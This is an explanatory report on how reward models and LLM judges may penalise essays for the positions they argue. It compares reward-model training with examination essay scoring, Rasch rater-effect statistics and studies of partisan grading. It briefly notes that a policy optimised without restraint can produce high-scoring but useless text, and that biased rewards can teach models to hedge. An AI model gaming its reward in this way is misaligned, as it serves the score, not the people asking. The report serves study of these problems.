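# Viewpoint bias in reward models for open-ended writing, and what essay scoring shows about detecting and correcting it

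## How writing is scored in model training and in examinations

A reward model is a program that gives a text a numerical score. Companies that build large language models use reward models in training. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. A reward model has viewpoint bias if it regularly gives lower scores to essays on one side of a question than to equally well-argued essays on the other. Training with such a reward model can teach the language model to argue the lower-scored side worse, or to hedge where it would otherwise take a position.

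Examination boards faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They pay people to score essays on disputed questions, and they need to know whether the scores reflect the quality of the argument or the scorer's agreement with it. More recently, they have had to ask the same about software that imitates human scorers. How much of their experience applies to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of scoring are.

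### From preferences to rewards

The standard way to build a reward model is part of a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but the paper is unusually detailed about the people who did the judging, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still teaches reward modelling in much the same form.

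OpenAI started with about 33,000 prompts, most of them requests that customers had typed into its interface. Its models wrote between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses supplied 36 judgments about which of two responses was better. About 40 contractors did the work, and any two of them agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons.

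The reward model itself is a language model whose last layer, the part that predicts the next word, has given way to one that outputs a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the scores to the contractors' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

The probability that text a is preferred to text b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))), where r_a and r_b are their scores, so it depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the pairs.

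Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should make its buses free, and responses a and b argue for and against with equal skill. If contractors pick a 55% of the time, the formula fits best when a's score is 0.2 higher than b's, because ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. A slight preference for one side, repeated over enough pairs, becomes part of the score even if no contractor intends it.

The finished reward model then takes the contractors' place. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized for it without restraint can end up producing text that scores well but is of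 no use to people.

An LLM judge does the same job as a reward model, but developers prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions and the texts to grade instead of fitting a model to recorded choices. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, with instructions to weigh accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The instructions include nothing about opinions. An auditor can, in principle, inspect the recorded choices behind a reward model. An LLM judge's leanings are harder to trace because they come from the whole of its earlier training and from the wording of the prompt.

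Much of the appeal of AI-made preference data is their low price. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a leading model costs under a cent, and offers the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-made data have little noise and more bias. For viewpoint effects, bias is the worse fault because noise averages out over thousands of comparisons and consistent bias does not. A rule of thumb cannot establish whether human choices really have little bias on political questions.

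Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use the resulting grade as the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes how this turns a vague preference into a single number, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats writing as a natural use for rubrics because an essay has no answer key. *Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics both to guide the model while it writes and to reward what it has written. Grading with a rubric still involves judgment. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a prompt about a museum exhibit, asks for exactly five artifacts, which a judge can count, but also for engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which leaves plenty of room for taste.

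### How an examination scores an essay

The GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, gives candidates 30 minutes to respond to a statement of opinion. According to the *Overview of the Analytical Writing Measure* by ETS, which runs the test, ETS tries out each task on real test takers beforehand and publishes the whole pool of tasks, along with scoring guides and sample essays with raters' comments. Each essay is scored for overall quality on a six-point scale. Candidates may argue as they like, and ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) tells universities that there is "no single best way to respond".

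The optional essay on the ACT, a college-admission test, presents an issue and three perspectives on it. Candidates may adopt one of these or offer their own, and ACT tells them in advance that their choice will not affect the score. On paper tests, according to ACT, two trained readers each score the essay from 1 to 6 in four domains: ideas and analysis, development and support, organization, and language use. Each domain score is the sum of the two readers' marks, and a third reader steps in when those marks differ by more than a point. The overall writing score is the rounded average of the four domain scores, which range from 2 to 12.

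Test developers use the term "construct" for the quality a score is meant to measure. The four domains define the construct for ACT's essay. For the GRE, it includes supporting ideas with relevant reasons and sustaining a coherent discussion, but not knowledge of any particular subject.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) studies more than 1,300 trained raters who scored short written answers in an American school assessment that about 1.7 million students took. In training, the raters studied a rubric, then "anchor" responses that exemplified each score point. They practised on further responses with feedback, and had to pass a qualifying test before scoring any student's work. Supervisors continued to check them after they qualified.

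Software now scores some exam essays. ACT fitted an engine to tens of thousands of essays that people had already scored, and the engine grades most essays that candidates type online. ACT sends human readers the essays that the engine cannot score with high confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. ETS uses its own engine, e-rater, alongside human ratings, and its principle is that any information used to produce a score should be valid evidence of writing proficiency. Of the scoring methods used in testing, these engines are the most similar to reward models, because both learn from human judgments to turn text into a number and can pick up biases in those judgments.

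### Where the two pipelines part

An examiner gives an absolute score. A 5 is supposed to mean the same thing on every topic, because the rubric and the sample essays define it. A reward has no such fixed meaning, since adding ten points to every score changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula. Annotators also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the model would fit the data just as well with a different constant added for each prompt. An essay that answers "argue for free buses" may get 2.1 and one that answers "argue against free buses" 1.6, but nothing in the training data puts those two scores on a common scale. Anyone who compares them in an audit has to justify the comparison. It is safer to score both essays under one neutral prompt.

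Having to choose between essays also affects how people judge them. An examiner who finds two essays equally good can give both a 5, but an annotator who must pick one needs a reason other than quality, and agreement with the conclusion is an easy one to find. Some annotation forms allow a tie, but Lambert notes that early projects used an eight-point scale that ruled it out. A preference dataset could therefore show a viewpoint effect even if the same people would show none when scoring the same essays one at a time against a rubric.

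The written standard also differs. Under the published excerpt from OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations, labelers judge whether an output is helpful, truthful and harmless, and in close calls they can ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The excerpt has no rule for a well-argued essay whose conclusion the labeler rejects, the case that ACT's promise to candidates covers. Yet about 8% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project, and had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

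OpenAI chose labelers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers on which texts were sensitive, a category that explicitly included political material. This was a sensible precaution against harmful output, but it may also have favored people who shared the researchers' sense of which opinions are sensitive, though nothing in the account shows that it did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that preference labels are judgments people make under particular instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and should not be treated as ground truth.

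Examinations and model training differ most in how the score is used. An examination score goes on a report, with a published margin of error. ETS gives the GRE essay a reliability of 0.77 and a standard error of 0.40 points, so a viewpoint effect of 0.2 points would be unfair but too small to detect in any one candidate's score. Candidates study the rubric and write towards it, but they cannot submit thousands of drafts and see the score of each one, which is roughly what a policy does in training.

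Optimization can enlarge a gap that an examination board might reasonably tolerate. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the starting odds of writing a rather than b by exp((r_a − r_b)/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the starting model argues for and against free buses equally often, every essay in favour has a reward lead of 0.2, and β = 0.1. The odds are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the even split becomes 88 to 12, whereas the same lead among annotators was only 55 to 45. Real training runs stop short of this optimum and the value of β is only illustrative, but the shift is in the same direction.

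Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, a study of whose opinions reward models favour, argues that only relative rankings matter, so any two reward models that rank responses the same way will produce the same trained model. This is true when developers keep the best of several samples, but too strong for training with a penalty, where the trained model's probabilities depend exponentially on the size of the gap between scores.

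By the same algebra, a viewpoint effect does no harm when it changes every candidate response's score by the same amount. For example, if a user asks for an essay against free buses and every response argues that position, a fixed deduction for the position leaves their ranking unchanged. But if the deduction grows with the firmness of the essay, a response that half-concedes the other side's case outscores one that does what the user asked.

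### What counts as a viewpoint effect

A viewpoint effect is a difference in score between texts that defend different positions but are of equal quality on the construct. Equal quality is hard to establish. Suppose an essay in favour of free buses gets a 5 and an essay against them gets a 4. The lower-scoring essay may claim that ridership fell in a town where it rose, rely on one anecdote while the other essay works through a city budget, or be sarcastic and badly paragraphed. A grader is right to deduct a point for any of these flaws if the construct includes the relevant quality, whether accuracy, support or style. The position itself explains the gap only if the gap remains when the two essays match on all of these qualities.

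Whether a deduction is legitimate thus depends on the construct the score is meant to measure. A false statement about ridership should lower a response's score a lot under instructions that emphasise truthfulness, but much less on the GRE, which does not test knowledge of particular subjects. On some questions the evidence favours one side, so even the best honest essay for the other side is weaker, and its lower score is not a viewpoint effect.

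A reader who dislikes an essay's conclusion may sincerely find the evidence for it thin. If a researcher tests that reader for bias by comparing only essays the reader gave equal marks for evidence, the comparison removes part of the effect it was meant to find. The researcher therefore needs a judgment of quality that is independent of the reader being tested.

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines several kinds of error that raters make when scoring essays. Severity is a tendency to score all texts lower than other raters do. A severe reader who takes a point off both bus essays leaves the gap between them unchanged. Uniform severity in a reward model has no effect for the same reason, since the constant cancels when two scores are compared. Halo is the spread of a rater's overall impression into scores for separate traits, so a rater who dislikes an essay's conclusion can end up giving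 it a low mark for organization.

Differential rater functioning is a change in a rater's severity that depends on some feature of the text or the writer. A reader who is strict only with essays against free buses shows it, as does a reward model with the same habit. Statistical tools such as the many-facet Rasch model can detect such a reader by comparing their scores with those of colleagues, but this fails if the colleagues share the habit. Eckes warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. This warning is quite relevant to a reward model fitted to the choices of 40 people who passed the same screening.

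Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same criteria, as when a reader grows stricter over a week of scoring. A reward model with fixed parameters cannot drift in this sense, but the annotators may drift over the months they spend producing its training data. An LLM judge's scores may also shift suddenly if its provider replaces the underlying model.

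## Statistical models that separate text quality from rater bias

Suppose an essay against free buses gets a 4. The essay may be mediocre, the rater may be strict with everyone, or the rater may be strict only with essays against free buses. One score isn't enough to tell which, so psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, fit a model to many scores at once and give each possible influence its own term. For essays, they most often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's model of test answers, and a "facet" is anything that can affect a score, such as the rater or the task.

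### The model term by term

The model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as a 3 and a 4:

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives the text score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the score just below it. The quality of the text on the construct is θ, the difficulty of the task is δ, and the severity of the rater is ρ. The threshold τ_k allows the step from 5 to 6 to be harder than the one from 3 to 4. These four terms are in logits, the unit of log odds. Some versions, including the one in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, multiply the right-hand side by 1.7, which only changes the unit.

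If a text has quality 1.0, the rater has severity 0.5, and the other terms are zero, the log odds are 0.5, so the odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1. If the rater gives one of the two scores, the chance that it is the higher one is about 0.62. With a rater of zero severity, the chance would be 0.73.

The model can separate quality from severity, neither of which is observed directly, because raters score some of the same essays. If two raters score the same 50 essays and one regularly gives lower marks, essay quality cannot explain the difference. If the stricter rater also shares some essays with a third, the model can place all three on one scale, even if the third and the more lenient rater have no essay in common. Only differences between the terms affect the probabilities, so the analyst must fix a zero point for each scale, for example by making the task difficulties sum to zero.

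Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, applied the model to a German-language test for foreign applicants to German universities. Each of the 1,359 candidates had their writing scored on three criteria by two raters from a pool of 29, all trained and licensed. The most severe rater was 4.26 logits stricter than the most lenient, about a third of the spread in the candidates' proficiency. Two candidates had the same average mark of 4.50, but after adjustment for rater severity, one had 4.85 and the other, whose raters were both very lenient, had 4.03. Using adjusted scores would have moved 183 candidates (13.5%) to a different level, 140 of them to a lower one.

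### Adding viewpoint and time

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict with everyone. To allow for differential rater functioning and drift, an analyst adds two interaction terms:

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − ρ_j − τ_k − λ_jv − κ_jt

Here λ_jv is the extra severity of rater j towards texts that defend position v, and κ_jt is the rater's departure from their usual severity at time t. Suppose the rater in the example has a λ of 0.4 for essays against free buses. The log odds for such an essay fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of the higher score falls from about 0.62 to about 0.52. For an equally good essay in favour, the chance stays at about 0.62.

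A penalty of this size is easy to miss in the marks. The thresholds Eckes estimated are 3.5 to 4 logits apart, and with that spacing a penalty of 0.4 logits lowers the expected mark by at most about 0.12 of a level.

Viewpoint bias is also hard to detect statistically in a single rater. Eckes studied gender bias with a rater-by-gender term, which works the same way as a term for viewpoint would. The scripts carried the candidates' full names, so raters could usually guess a candidate's gender. Of the 58 combinations of rater and gender in the writing test, only one stood out: a rater who was 0.38 logits too strict with men, with a standard error of 0.19. After a correction for the number of tests, no result was significant. The average rater had scored about 94 candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.4 logits among 58 combinations, after the same kind of correction,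 the standard error would have to be just under 0.10, which takes roughly four times as many essays per rater. Larger programs can detect bias in individual raters. *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition* (Engelhard and Myford, 2003) studied the readers of an American examination for high-school students. By Eckes's account, it found no gender effect in the readers as a group but did find individual readers whose scores for male students were regularly too high or too low.

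Finding an interaction does not by itself correct the scores. Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)*, a guide to software for these models, distinguishes reporting the interaction, which leaves every quality estimate unchanged, from building it into the model, which changes the estimates. The report is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a rater has a viewpoint effect, but a developer who wants training scores free of the effect needs the interaction built into the model. Any error in λ then passes into the corrected scores.

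The simplest way to model drift in rater severity is to add one term per period, shared by all raters. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that this captures only the average change, so it would miss one rater becoming stricter while another becomes more lenient. Estimating a separate severity for every rater in every period would capture both changes, but it requires many more estimates, each based on few essays. Uto therefore models a rater's severity in each period as following a normal distribution whose mean is their severity in the previous period. The standard deviation of that distribution measures how much the rater drifts.

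The link works better for human raters, whose standards tend to change gradually, than for an LLM judge, whose standards can jump when it is replaced. A statistical model designed for small changes will spread that jump over several periods. An auditor who knows the replacement date can treat the old and new versions as two different raters.

### What cancels in a comparison

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and comparisons remove some of these terms without any statistical correction. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, writes out the reason in a chapter on how British examination boards check their standards against one another. Senior examiners read two candidates' scripts and decide which is better. Let a judge's impression of script A be its quality minus the judge's severity, plus a random error e, and likewise for script B:

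D_A = θ_A − ρ + e_A

D_B = θ_B − ρ + e_B

The judge picks A if D_A is greater than D_B, so only the difference counts:

D_A − D_B = θ_A − θ_B + (e_A − e_B)

The severity ρ cancels. With the usual logistic form for the errors, the log odds of preferring A are θ_A − θ_B, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. This argument goes back to *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (Andrich, 1978). Andrich stressed that the design of the task removes severity, so the analyst need not estimate it or assume anything about how it varies between judges. Task difficulty also cancels if both texts answer the same prompt, and a judge's passing mood cancels if it raises or lowers their opinion of both texts equally.

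A viewpoint penalty attaches to only one of the two texts, so it stays. If A argues against free buses, B argues for them and the judge penalises A's position by λ, the log odds of preferring A are

θ_A − θ_B − λ

When quality is equal and λ is 0.4, the log odds are −0.4, and an even split becomes about 40 to 60. Andrich recognised the general problem that a judge's particular liking for one object, unlike general generosity, affects that object's comparisons with all the others. Andrich thought such likings less probable for test items than for foods, and noted that researchers could check for them. They are a much greater concern for essays on disputed questions.

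Comparison data thus correct for annotators who are strict or lenient, or who use different parts of a scale, but not for a preference about any feature that differs between the two texts, such as conclusion, tone or length. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) examines two arguments for the method, that people are better at comparative than at absolute judgment and that the results distil the aggregate view of expert judges. Even if the second argument is right, the results will be biased if that aggregate view includes a dislike of one conclusion.

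A reward model's viewpoint bias depends on the mix of annotators. Suppose three-quarters of them penalise essays against free buses by 0.4 logits and the other quarter penalise essays in favour by the same amount. When two equally good essays on opposite sides are compared, annotators prefer the one in favour about 55% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores it 0.2 logits higher. If the two groups were the same size, the gap would be zero, even though every annotator would still be biased.

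The examination boards had a similar worry about judges who favoured scripts from their own board. An analyst can look for this in the residuals, the gaps between the choices a judge made and those the model predicted. Most studies instead did not let judges compare scripts from their own board, since a judge from one board can compare scripts from two others. A question with two sides has no such outside judges, except perhaps people with no opinion on it. Another of the boards' practices is easier to apply to viewpoint bias. They did not allow ties, but some told judges to toss a coin if they could not separate two scripts, so that an undecided judge had an alternative to picking the one they agreed with.

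### When all raters share the penalty

Neither the scoring model nor the comparison model can separate a penalty shared by all raters from text quality, even with more data. If every rater takes 0.4 logits off essays against free buses, the predicted probability of every score is exactly the same as if those essays were 0.4 logits lower in quality and no rater penalised them. For example, a rater of severity 0.5 has a 0.52 chance of giving the higher mark to an essay of quality 1.0 with a penalty of 0.4, and the same chance with an essay of quality 0.6 and no penalty. In ordinary use, the shared penalty ends up in the quality estimates.

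An interaction term measures how raters differ from one another in their treatment of a position. The formula in *autopsych*, a program for Rasch analysis, has one term for the overall effect of belonging to a group and a separate term for the interaction between group and test item. If the groups were viewpoints, the overall term would mix any penalty that all raters share with any real difference in quality between the two sides' essays.

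Eckes faced this problem in the gender analysis, where women's writing came out 0.44 logits better than men's. Either women wrote better or the raters favoured them. Following earlier methodological work, Eckes accepted that such a gap is evidence about bias only if the researcher already knows how large it should be. A meta-analysis of 165 studies of verbal ability had found a slight advantage for women, including in essay writing, so Eckes concluded that the raters as a group were not biased. This is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the outside studies, whose essay scores presumably also came from human readers. There are no comparable studies of whether people write better essays for free buses or against them.

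In a later editorial, Eckes distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares a rater with other raters, from an external one, which compares the rater with an independent criterion. Only the external frame can reveal a penalty that the raters share, and only if the criterion is free of it. The usual criterion is a set of benchmark scores that expert raters have agreed on, and these scores will include the penalty if the experts share it.

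Matched pairs are one way to separate text quality (θ) from rater bias (λ). If researchers have good reason to believe that two essays are equally good, they can set the essays' θ values equal and use any consistent gap in scores to measure λ. Randomly assigning writers to sides is a weaker substitute. It makes the two groups of writers comparable, but one side may still be easier to argue well.

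Another option is a panel balanced by opinion, but balance removes the penalty completely only if the two camps are equally partisan. Suppose supporters of free buses penalise opposing essays by 0.6 and opponents penalise supporting essays by 0.2. The camps then differ by 0.8 in how they score the gap between the two sides' essays. Researchers can measure this difference without assuming anything about essay quality. It proves that opinion affects the scoring in at least one camp, but not how much of the 0.8 comes from each. With equal numbers from both camps, the panel's average would still favour supporting essays by 0.2.

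Viewpoint bias is hardest to detect when a reward model is audited alone, because without another rater for comparison, no number of scores can separate a viewpoint penalty from a difference in quality. Adding other reward models helps only to the extent that they do not share its biases, and they probably do share them if their developers trained them on similar preference data.

### A correction of OpenAI's summary ratings

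*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025), a paper for an April 2026 workshop, applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI had released from an early experiment in using human feedback to train summarization models. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models trained in different ways. The two baselines were summaries written by people and the first three sentences of each article. The dataset has 6,312 ratings.

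The raters did not agree especially well. On the 371 summaries that at least two people had scored, weighted kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s, which left little variation in the scores. The model identified three raters as mostly severe and three as consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale, which the model can detect because it gives each rater separate thresholds.

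Correcting for rater bias changed the ranking of the systems. By raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by a model trained on reference summaries and then one trained with human feedback. In the corrected estimates, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to the raters. Those who scored the top model, including rater 10, had been severe and had avoided the ends of the scale.

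The result shows that the choice of statistical model can change a ranking that developers might act on, but it is weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is right. Part of the change appeared before any correction for raters, since a Rasch-type model with no rater terms had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate the model with rater terms for all 19 systems together, so they fitted it to each system separately. Only 371 summaries had more than one rater, about 20 per system, which is little data for comparing the severity of 15 people. Each fit also has its own zero point, so comparing systems requires a further assumption, such as equal average severity across systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had no outside measure of quality to check the new ranking against, and they describe the results as a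 proof of concept.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did not test for viewpoint effects. Their model has terms for rater severity and use of the scale, but none for the position a text defends, and the four rating scales concern how well a summary represents an article. The correction would also do little for the usual kind of reward-model training, which uses preference pairs. It corrects absolute ratings, which developers use to evaluate systems. In preference pairs, the annotator's severity already cancels out, but any effect of viewpoint remains.

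### Doubts about using these models on AI data

The most practical doubt is whether there is enough data, because the model needs raters who score some of the same texts, and annotation projects often pay for only one rating per item. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, but warn that even this fails if one group of raters scores a set of texts that nobody outside the group sees. They also expect a few odd raters to do more damage in AI work than in examinations, since annotators are often fewer and less well trained.

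*Rating, Judges and Fairness* suggests connecting judges by rotating the pairs or having all judges score some common benchmark essays. If neither is possible, an analyst can assign texts to judges at random and treat each judge's share as equally good on average. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, examined whether benchmark essays could connect readers well enough to improve the detection of drift. Estimating a viewpoint term also requires each rater to score texts on both sides. If a rater sees only essays against free buses, a general severity of 0.4 and a viewpoint penalty of 0.4 look the same.

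In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) object that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent, holds each rater's severity constant across the people or texts they rate, and ignores the order of rating, although a brilliant essay may make the next one look worse. Their more general model lets raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good from bad, allows the previous case to influence the current one, and gives each rater a separate bias for each person or text.

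The last of these terms treats a rater's biases as independent random draws that average zero, so it does not by itself solve the viewpoint problem. A rater who regularly marks down one position violates that assumption. The penalty would make the rater look erratic, and an analyst would see the pattern only by sorting the estimated biases by position or adding position to the model as a variable. Mignemi and colleagues tested their model on judgments of smells and clinical assessments, so how it behaves on AI preference data is an open question. It also has many more terms to estimate, which makes sparse data a bigger problem.

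The standard model also assumes that a text's separate ratings reflect one underlying quality and are otherwise independent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this and found it approximately true. Ratings on the four scales correlated well, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. However, halo would produce the same result, because it makes the ratings correlate whether or not the qualities do.

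Critics of item response theory, the wider family to which Rasch models belong, have mostly focused on benchmarks, where language models are the test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. They found that standard estimation methods could become infeasible on very large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings if there were few models or if the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. These problems are less serious in essay scoring, because the texts take the place of the test takers and there can be thousands of them. But essays from a handful of language models may fall into clusters of quality rather than follow a normal distribution, and an audit of reward models may have only a dozen raters.

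*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. Item response theory defines ability as something other than the share of correct answers, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, and users may not realise this. When the model adjusts for raters, producing such differences is often the purpose. Eckes's two candidates had equal averages but deserved different adjusted scores because one had faced more lenient raters. The Rasch model also allows fewer of these differences than related models do, because two texts that the same raters have scored on the same criteria get equal estimates if their total scores are equal.

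A model can fit the data well without measuring the right thing. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted many-facet models separately to eight human raters and 17 LLM judges, who all scored the same 1,600 news summaries. Both fits passed the usual checks. The LLM panel separated good summaries from bad more reliably than the human panel did (0.95 against 0.86), though it had about twice as many raters. Yet the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven larger LLMs, so some of the disagreement came from weak raters in both panels. The rest could be noise, or something that one panel rewarded consistently and the other did not. If all the LLM judges shared a preference, the model would treat it as quality, and the estimates would, if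 anything, look more reliable.

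## Studies of whether human graders and annotators mark down views they reject

More data will not reveal a penalty that all raters share, so it matters how readily people penalise views they reject. Researchers have studied this mostly in American universities, where professors lean left and conservative activists have long accused them of marking down conservative students. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched salary records from 33 state universities with voter files. At the average university, 41% of faculty were Democrats and 12% Republicans.

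A grader can be biased against an essay's writer or against the position it argues. For example, one grader might mark down an essay on free buses after learning that its author is a Republican, whatever the essay argues, while another who knows nothing about the author might mark it down for opposing free buses. Bias against positions is the greater worry for reward models, which usually receive only the text, but most research on graders has looked at bias against writers.

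### Experiments with professors

Musgrave and Rom (2015) ran the experiment closest to the bus example. According to *Do professors favor liberal students?* (Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne, 2024), instructors rated answers to political essay questions. Each answer strongly supported either the Democratic or the Republican Party and came with a description of the student as a Democrat or a Republican. Woodzicka and colleagues count the experiment among the studies that found no tendency for liberal instructors to give conservative students lower grades.

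If instructors from both political parties score the same essays, researchers can compare the two groups' scores without knowing how good the essays are. But if the student's party always matches the side the essay takes, a gap in scores could come from either one. A null result is easier to interpret, because it suggests that neither had much effect, provided the instructors graded as they normally would.

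Woodzicka and colleagues thought explicit political labels might put instructors on their guard, so they used a subtler cue. They emailed professors an invitation to join a study of how professors evaluate students' logical reasoning. Each of the 98 professors in the final sample read a short biography of a student, Olivia O'Connor, and then her argument for keeping dining halls open around the clock, which the researchers had written to be fairly logical but easy to criticise. Only her photograph varied. In one version she had pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a colourful crocheted top, and in the other she wore a bun, pearls and business clothes. The professors rated the logic of her answer on three six-point items and later guessed her politics.

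On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 6 (extremely conservative), professors guessed that the student with pink hair was a 2.63 and the student with the bun a 3.23. The photograph made no significant difference to the logic ratings, which averaged 3.67 with a standard deviation of 0.86. The 25 conservative professors gave the student with the bun 4.17 for logic and the student with pink hair 3.56, but that gap could easily be chance in so small a group. Woodzicka and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.075 for it, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.15.

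These results do not rule out a fairly large bias. If half the professors saw each photograph, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations, or about half a point on the six-point scale, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require nearly 800 professors. The cue was also mild, since professors took the student with the bun for a moderate, so the study did not compare a liberal student with a conservative one.

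Every professor read the same argument for longer dining hours, which is hardly a political position. The study tests whether professors favour a writer who looks liberal, and a professor without that bias might still mark down an essay that argues against free buses.

### Grade records

Professors grading their own courses have no reason to suspect an experiment, and their records cover thousands of students. Kemmelmeier et al. (2005) followed 3,890 students at a large public university for four years. According to Inside Higher Ed, they looked for a link between students' politics and their grades in particular fields, adjusting for college-admission test (SAT) scores, overall grades, gender and ethnicity. They found no link in sociology, American studies and other fields that liberal students favour. In economics and business, which conservative students favour, conservatives had an advantage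 equivalent to 0.25 points on the four-point grade scale.

That advantage is hard to attribute to graders' opinions. It appeared in large courses as well as small seminars, and large courses tend to use multiple-choice tests, which graders' opinions can't affect. Conservative students may just be more interested in business. Self-selection also weakens the null result, because conservatives who choose sociology may be unusually interested in it, and their extra effort could hide a penalty.

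*Is Collegiate Political Correctness Fake News?* (Woessner, Maranto and Thompson, 2019) used survey answers that 7,207 students gave in their first and fourth years of college. Liberal students reported higher college grades even after the researchers adjusted for social background, demographics and SAT scores. Al-Gharbi, in *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, puts the gap at less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

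Students' choice of field could produce a gap this small. Kemmelmeier and co-authors found that students of all political views get lower average grades in the fields conservatives prefer. Suppose grades in those fields are 0.3 points lower, and the share of conservatives who study them is 20 percentage points higher than the share of liberals. Conservatives' average grade would then be 0.06 points lower even if every grader were fair. Weaker preparation is a less likely explanation, since the conservatives in Woessner and colleagues' data had higher high-school grades than the liberals.

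The average gap can also be small even when particular essays are penalized heavily. Suppose professors take 0.4 points off any essay that defends a conservative position. If conservative students write such essays in a third of their courses, and the essays count for a quarter of the grade in those courses, their overall average falls by only about 0.03 points. Self-censorship would shrink the gap further. Al-Gharbi notes that many right-of-center students censor themselves because they fear for their grades. Students who write what the professor wants to read avoid the penalty, so it doesn't appear in their grade records.

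In *Partisan Grading*, Bar and Zussman (2012) matched 59,874 grades from an elite American university with the voter registrations of the 417 professors who gave them, only 27 of them Republicans. They did not know the students' politics. Republicans used the ends of the scale more, giving the top grade, A+, 8.0% of the time, against 3.5% for Democrats, and grades of C− or below 6.2% of the time, against 4.0%. Bar and Zussman also compared grades the same students received from professors of each party. Relative to White students, Black students did 0.22 points worse with Republican professors than with Democratic ones.

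This study's data include neither the students' politics nor anything they wrote, so Woodzicka and colleagues are wrong to cite it as evidence that liberal instructors do not penalise conservative students. The study links graders' politics to the grades they award, although Bar and Zussman point out that the pattern could come from differences in either teaching or grading. They also could not tell whether Republicans graded Black students too low or Democrats graded them too high, because they had no independent measure of the students' performance. An auditor who compares two camps of raters also needs an independent measure of quality to tell which camp's ratings are off.

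Students' choice of professors complicates all of these studies. If some professors penalise opposing views and the students at risk avoid them, grade records understate the penalty. Baum and colleagues found that liberal students at one state university took more courses from Democrats than conservative students did, mainly once they began choosing electives. To account for this, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course at times when instructors of different parties were teaching it, and found no overall effect of professors on students' politics. Applying the same comparison to grades would improve on the existing studies, but researchers would still need the essays to isolate the effect of the position argued.

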